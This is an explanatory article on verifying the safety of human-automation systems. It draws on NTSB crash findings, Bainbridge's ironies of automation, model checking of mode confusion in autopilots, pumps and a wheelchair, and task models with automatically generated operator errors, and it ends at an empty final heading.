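# Verifying the safety of systems that combine automation and human operators

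## What is being verified, and why human operators make it hard

Verifying a system that combines automation and human operators means showing that the people and the machine together stay out of dangerous states. Examples of such systems include aircraft, infusion pumps (bedside devices that deliver a drug at a programmed rate), partly automated cars, hospital screening programmes and AI agents that wait for a person's approval before acting. Engineers call them socio-technical systems because their behaviour depends on people, their organisation and technology together. The field draws on computer science, psychology and reliability engineering. It is a separate field because each part of such a system can pass its own tests while the combination fails.

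### An example: the supervised car

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit the back of a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a feature that steers within the lane and holds a set speed and following distance. The driver can take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

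The car's automatic emergency braking had done well in tests by three safety-rating organisations, but none had tested it against a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason disrupts surrounding traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

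The driver would have passed most checks too. NTSB ruled out his licensing, his experience with the car and intoxication as factors, and found that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze and triggered an alert whenever he looked away for five continuous seconds. He received two alerts in the last 30 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, between looks at the centre screen. Each glance reset the timer, so the monitor classed him as attentive. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash.

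The brakes had met their test standard, the cruise control worked as designed, and the driver met the driver monitor's requirements. But no test had covered a car approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed while its driver relied on it to do the driving.

Some arithmetic shows how tests of the parts can mislead. A joint failure is a case in which the automation fails and the operator fails to catch it, and its probability is

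P(joint failure) = P(automation fails) × P(operator misses it, given that the automation has failed).

The chance that the automation and its human supervisor both miss a hazard depends on how often supervisors miss the hazards that the automation misses, which can differ from how often people miss hazards when driving by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and that people driving by hand miss one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one in 100,000. But if people supervising the automation miss half of the vehicles it misses, the joint rate is one in 2,000, which is fifty times higher, even though the separate test results for the automation and the drivers are unchanged.

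### Terms

An operator is a person who controls, supervises or approves the actions of automation while it is in use. A safety property is a statement that the system never reaches a named dangerous state, or reaches it less often than a stated rate. An example is "the car never hits a stationary vehicle that has been in clear view for ten seconds", which can be checked, unlike "the car is safe".

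Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Validation means showing that the model and the property match the real system and what people need from it. A verified system can easily fail validation. An engineer could prove that the Ford's monitor always responds to five unbroken seconds of looking away, but that would be the wrong property for a driver who looks up for a fraction of a second at a time. The model can also be wrong. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that an analyst working from an invalid model may find problems that the real system does not have and miss ones that it does.

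Trust is how far people are willing to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far it deserves reliance. Researchers use the terms loosely. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes trust in automation in terms of an agent's reliability under uncertain conditions, which is closer to trustworthiness, and distinguishes it from the mutual trust between teammates. The difference between trust and trustworthiness matters in practice because a change that raises only trust can make a system more dangerous.

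### The roles people hold

In direct control, the person does the task and the automation helps on request. In supervision, the automation acts continuously while the person watches and steps in when needed, which was the Ford driver's job. In approval, the automation stops before certain actions and waits for the person to allow or reject them. In a fallback role, the person may attend to something else until the automation hands the task back.

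What needs verifying depends on the operator's role. A supervisor has to notice without prompting that something is wrong. An approver is prompted, but has to be able to judge the action from what the screen shows. The main concern for a fallback operator is time, since someone who was reading a minute ago must work out what is going on before acting.

Researchers have long ranked these arrangements on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, traces the scales back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The best-known scale today is for cars and comes from the engineering body SAE International. BlueCruise sits at Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver becomes a fallback, and Levels 4 and 5 need nobody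 behind the wheel. When US regulators stepped up their investigation of Tesla's supervised driving feature in 2026, Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* noted that only one consumer product went beyond Level 2, a Mercedes system authorised for certain roads in California and Nevada.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. "Operator" here has a narrower meaning than usual, referring to someone who directs all of the work. An approver deals with the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.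 Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also warn that users who have stopped paying attention may approve requests without checking them, and that the agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

Levels of automation are useful for assigning responsibility but are a poorer guide to behaviour. A Level 2 label establishes who should be watching the road, but whether that person will do so has to be established by observation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) cautioned in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing it. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. They agree with Kaber that existing models may not describe operators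 in complex systems, and that the gap between prediction and real-life observation is frustrating.

### How operators lose track

Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, or what that mode will do. For example, a driver who has seen the cruise control slow for stopped cars at 50 mph may wrongly assume it will do so at 70. Bolton and colleagues attribute mode confusion to interfaces that give too little feedback and to operators' misunderstanding of how the automation works. It leads operators to take the wrong action or omit a necessary one. When the machine then does something unexpected, researchers call this "automation surprise".

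Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a driver who hears no warning may conclude that there is no hazard. The NTSB uses the broader term "overreliance" for operating an automated system without properly monitoring it or in situations it wasn't designed for, and it found that overreliance was a cause of the San Antonio crash.

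An operator who has lost situation awareness no longer has a current understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An alarm signals that the operator needs this understanding but does not restore it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, gives the classic explanation of why good automation causes these problems. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable tries to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, that means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

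Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may now be a novice. Knowledge of the process also decays, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who must act at once has no time to do this. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than average.

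Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible" and concluded that an alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper when a computer makes decisions using more factors, and more quickly, than a person can. The operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable, although the designer may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

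She proposed several remedies: a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, automatic shut-down where that is simple and cheap, and automation that fails obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. None of them is complete. Simulators, for example, cannot prepare operators for faults that nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

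Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If that is right, a good early safety record partly reflects skills that automation keeps later operators from developing, so it may not predict how safe the system will be once they take over.

Her case rests on argument and on small studies of process control, so the half-hour figure may not hold on a motorway or in a hospital ward. Her general claim that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation has held up better. The NTSB says the same, drawing on decades of later research in several industries. This line of thought can fairly be criticized for treating the operator only as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's term to the discipline itself, which tries to suppress variation in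 human performance through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of those measures would work without that variation. Moments before the San Antonio crash, for example, the driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford saw the same stopped Honda and changed lanes around it.

### Three difficulties that recur

Human operators make verification hard because their behaviour has no specification. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that simulation and proof both need models of the machine, its environment and the human. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and knowledge of the application helps them model the environment. The human is considerably harder to model because the conditions that drive performance, such as workload, boredom, trust and situation awareness, are hidden, and researchers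 have no agreed formal definition even of workload. Wang and Pinto add that safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as a mitigation for the machine's hazards. Analysts who do this count on the operator to catch failures without examining how the operator might fail. Any proof about the whole system therefore relies on an assumption about how the operator behaves, and the result often depends on that assumption.

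People's behavior also changes as they use a system. Studies that NTSB reviewed found that drivers were more likely to do other things, and to look away for longer, with partial automation on than when driving manually. Drivers also adapt to the safeguards. In a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators re-created the position in a similar car and found that the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking at the windshield. Because behavior changes with use, results from people who are new to a system are weak evidence of how they will behave a year later.

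The third difficulty is that the failures that matter are rare. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident in its safety statistics. Rarity also makes operators more likely to miss a failure. In laboratory work that NTSB cites, people could usually spot a sudden, obvious road hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% did, people with a brief view missed the hazard in 57% of trials. An experimenter who stages a failure every few minutes to collect enough data is therefore testing a more alert operator than the one on the road.

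Some practitioners conclude that checking safety at the end of development is too late. Aarset (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the design professor Ole Andreas Alsos, who argues that designers must build safety into the relationship between people, organisations and technology from the beginning. Designers who do this still need evidence that they have succeeded, and the kind of evidence they need depends on the question they are trying to answer.

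| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | For the supervised car |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search of models | Can the modelled system reach a dangerous state at all? | Is there a mode in which the display looks normal and the car will not brake? |
| Error probabilities | How often will an operator fail at a given task? | How often does a supervising driver miss a stopped vehicle? |
| Expert hazard analysis | In what ways could the system cause harm? | What if the driver and the car each leave the braking to the other? |
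| Experiments | What do people do under controlled conditions? | How quickly do drivers brake when the car does not? |
| Operating records | How often does harm occur in real use? | How many crashes occur per million miles with the feature on? |
| Accident investigations | How did a particular failure come about? | Why did nobody brake in San Antonio? |
| Safety cases | Does all the evidence together justify a stated use? | Is hands-free driving at 75 mph safe enough on this road? |

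## Checking interfaces and operators' mental models by exhaustive search

Model checking is an automatic search through every sequence of events possible in a simplified model of a system. It can check whether a supervised car, as modeled, can ever enter a mode in which the display looks normal but the car will not brake. Test drives are a poor way to settle this because testers try only some sequences of events. Computer scientists proposed model checking for programs that run several processes at once, and since the 1990s researchers have also used it on displays, controls and operators' beliefs.

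### How model checking works

A model checker needs a list of variables, each with a limited set of values, and a list of rules for changing them. A state is one combination of values, and a transition is a step that the rules allow from one state to another, such as a button press. Bolton and colleagues use the example of a light with two switches, as on many staircases. Flipping a switch moves it between up and down, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

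Suppose both switches start down, so the light is off. Flipping either switch turns the light on, which gives two new states, one with switch 1 up and one with switch 2 up. From either of those, flipping the other switch gives a fourth state, with both switches up and the light off. Every further flip leads back to one of these four states, so the search is finished.

The analyst writes the property to be checked in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. An example for the light is

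AG (Light = Off ⇒ EF (Light = On))

Here A means "on every path", E means "on at least one path", G means "in every state along it" and F means "in some state along it". The formula says that, whatever anyone has done so far, if the light is off, some sequence of flips would turn it on. The model has only four states. The light is off in two of them, and a single flip turns it on from either, which proves that the property holds for the model.

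Suppose someone has only ever used switch 1 and believes that up means on. As a formula, the belief is AG (Switch 1 = Up ⇒ Light = On). The search finds that the formula is false and returns a counterexample, a path to the violation. In this path, flipping switch 1 and then switch 2 leaves switch 1 up and the light off. The path is often more useful to a designer than just knowing that the formula is false, because the designer can replay it on the real device.

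A model with four states is very small. Each extra on-off variable can double the number of states, so thirty of them can give more than a billion combinations, and a dial with 100 settings can multiply the total by 100. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and it makes the search run out of memory or time long before the model contains everything in the real system. Symbolic model checking helps by representing large sets of states compactly instead of listing them one at a time. It works best when the states follow a regular pattern, and Campos and Harrison noted in their 1997 review, *Formally Verifying Interactive Systems*, that software is usually less regular than hardware. Continuous quantities, such as speed or altitude, are even harder to handle, and in 2013 Bolton and colleagues put the limit at about half a dozen of them.

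Theorem proving, in which a person guides a computer through a deductive proof, avoids much of the state explosion problem because it does not have to visit states one by one. It has traditionally required a lot of expert labour, though AI-written proofs are reducing the amount. Bolton and colleagues also think it is less likely to reveal problems the analyst did not anticipate, because the analyst guides the proof. To find such problems, analysts therefore usually deal with state explosion through abstraction, leaving out whatever does not affect the property being checked and searching the rest exhaustively.

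### Checking the interface alone

The easiest models to build include only the device's screens and buttons, not the operator. Campos and Harrison sorted the properties worth checking into three classes. Visibility concerns what the interface shows, for example whether every action produces feedback. Reachability concerns what the user can do, including whether actions can be undone. Reliability concerns whether the system behaves consistently, for example whether a button always has the same effect in a given mode.

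The same two researchers built a tool called IVY for this work. The purpose, according to Campos and Harrison, in *Interaction Engineering Using the IVY Tool*, is to make the analysis of usability systematic and repeatable, and so less subjective. Bolton and colleagues describe how they applied it to a syringe pump, which delivers medication according to a prescription that someone enters through a small screen and a few buttons. The model of the interface had 54 states. For every pair of states X and Y, the researchers checked

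AG (Interface = X ⇒ EF (Interface = Y))

which comes to nearly 3,000 formulas. All of them were true, so the modelled interface has no dead ends. A nurse who has wandered into the wrong menu can always get back. The formula promises only that a route exists, however. The route may take twenty key presses, and the nurse may not find it.

A check on an infusion pump came out differently. Three messages on the top line of its screen indicated that the pump was delivering medication, and the researchers checked that one of the three appeared exactly when the pump was infusing:

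AG (Pump is infusing ⇔ Top line shows message 1, 2 or 3)

The property failed. In the counterexample, the user pressed a function key during an infusion, and a different message replaced the top line, which normally shows that the drug is flowing. The drug was still flowing, but the top line no longer showed this.

This violation proves that, in the model, someone can reach a state in which the top line hides what the pump is doing, but not that anyone will be confused. The nurse who pressed the key may remember that the infusion is running, or may see it from some other sign. A colleague who walks up a minute later doesn't have that memory to rely on. The model includes neither person, so the flaw is only a precondition for mode confusion. Bolton and colleagues say that a usability expert or an experiment has to judge each violation. Campos and Harrison likewise held in 1997 that only experiment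 finally shows how usable a system is. They argued for checking first because changes that follow from late experiments are expensive.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues listed design features that tend to produce mode errors, which gives analysts specific preconditions to look for. They include displays with more than one meaning, missing feedback, unintended side effects, and mode changes without any operator action. Bolton and colleagues report that Joshi and co-workers found an instance of every feature on the list in a simplified model of an aircraft's flight guidance system. This shows that a machine can search for the features, but it is little evidence of how many of the instances would ever trouble a pilot.

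### Comparing the automation with what the operator believes

To find operator confusion, the analyst has to include the operator's beliefs in the model. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) represents the automation and the operator's mental model of it as two machines, runs them side by side through every possible sequence of events, and counts any point where they disagree as a surprise.

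Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, such as at a fixed vertical speed or at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. The pilot can separately arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. If altitude capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

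One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and selected a vertical speed. At 4,000 feet the captain switched to holding airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot automatically entered a special pitch mode to begin levelling off, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel, which put the aircraft back into an ordinary climb with nothing armed to end it. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened, by which time it could have been in another aircraft's airspace. The only indication that the autopilot could now miss the selected altitude had been a small display window that went from "ALT" to blank.

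Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. A third variable is the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft will level off. The pilot in the model assumes that once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. The property is that this belief is always correct. The search broke it in three steps:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off | Aircraft will level off |
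|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

This took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the late 1990s. Leveson and Palmer had already found the same problem by checking a specification by hand, and had proposed a repair that kept capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. When Rushby made the change, the search found a new surprise. Pressing the altitude-hold button during the climb now disarmed the capture, although the pilot believed it was still armed. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found another surprise. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time to cancel, after levelling off had begun, would think the capture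 was cancelled while the aircraft went on levelling off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the capture button during levelling off, and a search of all seven reachable states found no disagreement.

The sequence is good evidence for automatic search over inspection by eye. Leveson and Palmer were careful enough to warn that their repair might have side effects, but even they did not report what the search found in under a second. The clean result for the final model is less impressive, because the model leaves the pilot's belief unchanged when the autopilot ignores the button. This amounts to assuming that the pilot knows the button has no effect at that moment. A pilot who does not know this could press it, believe the capture was cancelled, and be surprised.

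Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any time, which produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that came on whenever capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With these changes, no action by the pilot led to a surprise. An analyst can use the same method to compare displays before anyone builds them, although the result depends on pilots looking at the display.

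A violation here proves more than an interface flaw does, because it shows that someone who holds this belief and acts on it can end up with an aircraft that behaves differently. This matters only if pilots really hold that belief and the model matches the autopilot. Rushby writes that he has "no idea" whether his specification accurately represents the real one. His model also permits physically impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. These extra behaviours don't invalidate a proof of safety, because a system that is safe with them is also safe without them. They can produce false alarms, however, so somebody has to check whether each counterexample could really happen. This counterexample is convincing because a real captain had already done the same thing in a simulator.

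Analysts can also start from a full model of the automation and work out what an operator needs to believe. Bolton and colleagues describe a method for this by Heymann and Degani. The analyst first groups the automation's states into classes that the operator must be able to tell apart, such as "will level off" and "will not". An algorithm then merges states within each class wherever this causes no contradiction. The result is the smallest mental model that never misleads the operator. This model also serves as a specification for the display, which must show at least enough for the operator to keep the model up to date.

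On the MD-88, climbing with capture armed and already levelling off both belong to the class "will level off", but the two states cannot be merged. If the pilot selects vertical speed, the aircraft still levels off in the first state but climbs without limit in the second. Either the pilot has to know about this distinction, which seems like an internal detail, or the designer has to remove it. Rushby suggests using the size of the simplest adequate model as a measure of the load on the operator. If even that model has many states, the system may be too complex for people to use reliably.

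People may not have anything like these models in their heads. Bolton and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete and unstable, have no firm boundaries, and are hard for people to "run". People also simplify them to save effort. A finite list of states and rules has none of these limitations. Rushby replies that the aim is to find error-prone designs, not to do psychology. He argues that testing a plausible belief, taken from training material or suggested by specialists, is enough, because a design that contradicts such a belief is bad regardless of who is flying. This seems right for finding faults, but it can't show that a design has none, since a design that agrees with one tidy model may still confuse a pilot whose model is patchy or has changed since training.

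### When the machine blocks the operator's plan

Bolton and colleagues distinguish another approach, which models what operators know about reaching their goals. The search looks for states in which the machine prevents operators from reaching a goal, or lets them reach it in a way that their procedures do not include. They put Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau's work in this category, although the two say their method compares the machine with the user's mental model, as Rushby's does. The approaches overlap in practice, and Bolton and colleagues found no study that compares how well each detects problems.

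*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) extends Rushby's scheme in two ways. First, it loosens the test of agreement between the user's beliefs and reality. Rushby requires an exact match, but people often know that they can't predict exactly what a machine will do. Someone who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and would be surprised only by a third outcome or by nothing at all. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore require only that the machine never does anything the user has ruled out and never fails to do anything the user counts on. Second, they model the user's senses, because people compare their expectations with what they perceive, which may differ from what happens.

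Bredereke and Lankenau applied this to Rolland, a motorised wheelchair with sonar and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick, but software takes over to steer around obstacles and then returns to the original heading. Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair a great deal, supplied the mental model. The pair extracted a model of the machine from its source code only afterwards, so that reading the code would not influence his account of what he believed. The detailed models were far too large to search, so they kept only distinctions that mattered for safety. For example, they replaced a speed range of −42 to 84 cm per second with "standstill", "slow" and "fast". The reduced models had about 100,000 states.

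Having to write down what the user can see revealed one confusion before any search was run. In a tight turn, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards. If an obstacle is beside the back of the chair and behind the user's head, the software brakes or changes course for no reason that the user can see.

The search then found two problems that were new to both of them. The first arises because people feel a joystick immediately but take longer to feel acceleration, so a user can issue a second command before sensing any response to the first. They judged this not to be serious at 6 km/h. The second was that Lankenau mistakenly believed the wheels returned to straight ahead whenever the wheelchair stopped, but the user can turn them while the wheelchair is stationary. This matters in a tight space, where a driver who waits until the chair is moving to steer may not reach full steering angle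 soon enough to clear an obstacle.

The paper's best result is that a search exposed a false belief an expert user had held for so long. The repairs are less reassuring. Bredereke and Lankenau resolved the steering problem by correcting Lankenau's belief, and the vision problem by adding to the model that he knew the limits of his eyesight. (They also suggested a light to show when the software is in control.) After these changes the search found no further confusion. They call this a proof, but only for this specific user and only as long as his mental model stays the same, so the next owner of the wheelchair may share his original mistake.

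Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* gives a plainer example of a blocked goal, involving the North American emergency number, 911. Person A is talking to B when B falls ill. A puts B on hold, calls 911, and then wants to go back to B to ask about symptoms. To do that, A must put the emergency operator on hold, which the telephone system does not allow. Each feature works as designed. A should have set up a three-way call at the start, but nothing had warned A that the usual way of switching between callers would stop working. A violation of this kind proves that a sensible procedure can fail in the modelled system when the person needs it, but it does not show how often people follow that procedure.

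Bredereke examined 22 examples of unwanted interactions between telephone features, compiled by industry practitioners, and identified 12 mode confusions in 8 of them. His analysis was informal and did not use a model checker. Most of the confusions came from users not knowing how the system behaved. Four came from users leaving something out when they simplified their knowledge to plan the immediate task, which is how Bredereke explains the emergency call. Such users might answer questions about the telephone correctly and still make the mistake, so mental models extracted by interview may differ from the ones people use under pressure.

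### A true proof about the wrong model

A model checker's result is as certain as a calculation, but it applies only to the model. Whether it also holds for the device depends on how the analyst built the model, and analysts do this in different ways. In *Modelling and analysing the interactive behaviour of an infusion pump*, Campos and Harrison (2011) worked from a manual and a computer simulation of the device. They suggest that such analyses could help buyers compare products before purchase, when they may have nothing better than the manual. But manuals leave things out, so a model based on the owner's manual for the Ford in the San Antonio crash could have supported a valid proof that the car would brake.

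Bredereke and Lankenau's model was closer to the machine because they worked from its source code, but they still translated the code by hand. The link can be tighter when the software is a table of states and events. In *Safety analysis of software components using model checking*, Harrison analysed a controller with 93 states and 30 events for a device with three motor-driven syringes. The table for the analysis came directly from the data structure that drives the controller, which rules out copying mistakes, but the motors may not respond as the table specifies.

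Industry has been slower to adopt these methods for interfaces than for hardware and communication protocols, where Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as already routine in 2002. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that this was because interface designers did not normally produce formal models and because temporal logic is easy to get wrong. To address these problems, researchers have built tools that translate ordinary interface code into models automatically, or that let designers fill in tables instead of writing formulas. These tools make the analysis easier, but the designer still has to decide which beliefs to test.

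Pairing a simple model with a richer one can make up for what the simple model leaves out. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined an exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft to find automation surprises early in design. A simulation can include timing and continuous motion that would be too complex for a model checker to handle, but it covers only the runs that somebody chooses to try.

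Some failures would not show up in any of these comparisons. Rushby notes that his approach does not address problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention, or by difficulty in recalling the right mental model. The driver in San Antonio understood his car's automation but was looking at the centre screen, so a search would have found no false belief.

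## Checking whole systems with models of operator tasks and errors

Comparing a machine with its operator's beliefs can miss failures that start with something the operator does or forgets to do. To find these, an analyst has to add the operator's actions to the model. The simplest way is to let the modelled operator press any control at any time and check whether harm can follow. For many systems, it obviously can. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu point out in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (2012) that a pilot can always crash an aircraft. The search would return a path in which the pilot flies into the ground, which does not help designers improve the cockpit.

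A more useful model restricts the operator to what a competent person would do. Human factors engineers already describe this behavior when they design procedures, displays and training, often as a task model that lists the steps an operator takes to reach a goal and the conditions for each step. Once an analyst translates the task model into the model checker's language, the checker searches the combined behavior of the operator, the machine and their surroundings. The analyst can then check directly for harm, such as a car running a red light, instead of for a display feature that might confuse someone.

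### How a task model becomes part of the search

Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, describe a language for this purpose, the Enhanced Operator Function Model. In this language, an activity is something the operator is trying to achieve, such as driving at a chosen speed. Activities split into smaller activities and finally into single actions, which can be physical, such as pressing a pedal, or mental, such as memorising a number. A rule at each split determines how many of the parts the operator must do and in what order, for example all of them in sequence or exactly one.

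At any moment, each activity or action is ready (waiting to start), executing or done. The analyst can attach three conditions to an activity: a precondition for starting it, a repeat condition for doing it again, and a completion condition that is true once it has achieved its purpose. The structure of the task matters too. An activity can start only when its turn has come, meaning that the larger activity it belongs to is under way and the ordering rule allows it. It can end only when the operator has finished enough of its parts. Together these requirements govern every move:

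| Move | When an activity can make it |
|---|---|
| Ready to executing | Its turn has come, the precondition is true and the completion condition is false |
| Ready to done | Its turn has come, but the completion condition is already true |
| Executing to executing again | Its parts are finished, the repeat condition is true and the completion condition is false |
| Executing to done | Its parts are finished and the completion condition is true |
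| Done to ready | The larger activity repeats or resets |

The activity of accelerating, for example, has the precondition that the car is going slower than the driver wants. It is complete when the car reaches the desired speed, or when traffic or a traffic light needs the driver's attention. Sometimes the conditions allow more than one action. A driver can make room for a merging car by speeding up or slowing down, and the model checker tries both.

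### A car that runs a red light

Bolton and his co-authors tried the language on a car with a simple cruise control. In the model, the car travels towards a traffic light through seven positions, from "very very far" to "at intersection", and its speed can be slow, moderate or fast. At the fourth position another car may join from a ramp. The light stays green for four steps, yellow for one and red for three. At each position the driver acts and the car then moves on, unless it has stopped. The driver's three tasks are to keep to the desired speed, avoid merging traffic and respond to the light. The driver can respond to the light by braking when very close to it, or by taking the foot off the accelerator earlier and rolling to a stop.

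The property is that the car is never at the intersection, still moving, while the light is red:

AG ¬(Position = At intersection ∧ Light = Red ∧ Speed ≠ Stopped)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The search found a violation. In Bolton and Bass, in *Using Task Analytic Models to Visualize Model Checker Counterexamples*, the raw output for this example runs to 44 steps, many of them only changes between ready, executing and done. Four events matter:

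1. The driver reaches the desired speed, which is moderate, and switches on the cruise control.
2. Another car arrives on the ramp. The driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns yellow. The driver releases the accelerator to roll to a stop, and the car slows down.
4. The car reaches its cruising speed and holds it, so it arrives at the red light still moving.

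The driver followed the task model throughout. This car has no cruise control indicator, so the driver can tell that cruise control is on only when the car keeps its speed with nobody pressing the accelerator. That sign disappeared when the driver accelerated for the merging car. When the driver then released the accelerator, the car slowed from fast to moderate, which felt like the beginning of a stop, so the driver did not brake.

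The modelled driver does not remember switching on the cruise control. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the search would not have found the problem if they had given the driver this memory. The result shows that a driver who forgets can run the light while otherwise driving properly, but it does not show how often drivers would forget. It also shows that a more capable model of the operator is not always better for finding faults.

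To fix the problem, Bolton and his co-authors added a dashboard light that shows whether the cruise control is on, and changed the driver's task so that the driver checks this light before deciding how to slow down. The search then found no violation. As with Rushby's light for altitude capture, the proof depends on the driver looking at the light. This is easy to overlook because the language gives the modelled operator all the information available at each moment, with no limits on attention or perception.

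### Generating errors automatically

Real operators skip steps, repeat them and press the wrong keys. An analyst can write such errors into a task model by hand, but only the ones that the analyst thinks of. In a 2019 study, Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, generate them automatically instead. Their software takes the rules for moving between ready, executing and done, and adds moves that break those rules. It also lets the operator enter or remember the wrong thing. The driving examples here are only illustrations:

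| Error | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Treats a step as done when it is not | Forgets to switch off the cruise control |
| Intrusion | Starts a step at the wrong time | Presses the cruise button while trying to slow down |
| Restart | Goes back to the beginning of an activity | Sets the cruising speed all over again |
| Delay | Stays put when it is time to move on | Keeps rolling when it is time to brake |
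| Wrong value | Enters or remembers something incorrectly | Sets 70 instead of 50 |

Each generated error corresponds to a condition that the operator failed to act on, which gives the designer a clue about the cause. For instance, an operator who starts an activity when its precondition is false has probably missed the information the precondition refers to, and displaying it more clearly might help.

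If the number of errors were unlimited, the modelled operator could do almost anything, and the search would again find that a pilot can always crash the aircraft. The analyst therefore sets a maximum, and the software stops adding errors once it reaches that number. If the search finds no violation, then no combination of generated errors up to the maximum leads to one. The analyst can also restrict errors to one kind or to one part of the task.

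Bolton had previously worked on two narrower methods. The 2012 method replaced each action with a structure that let the operator skip it, repeat it or do something else. The other, which Bolton and Bass described in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, simulated lapses of attention that affect whole activities, such as leaving one out or finishing it too early. Each found a problem that the other could not reproduce. The 2019 method found both problems. This is some evidence that its list of errors is more complete, but two problems are a small test.

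Cunha, Macedo and Kang used Alloy, a modelling language with its own automatic analyser, to add operator errors to task models. Their general error model covers inserted and omitted actions, and they tried it on a tool that air traffic controllers use to manage arriving aircraft.

### What the searches found

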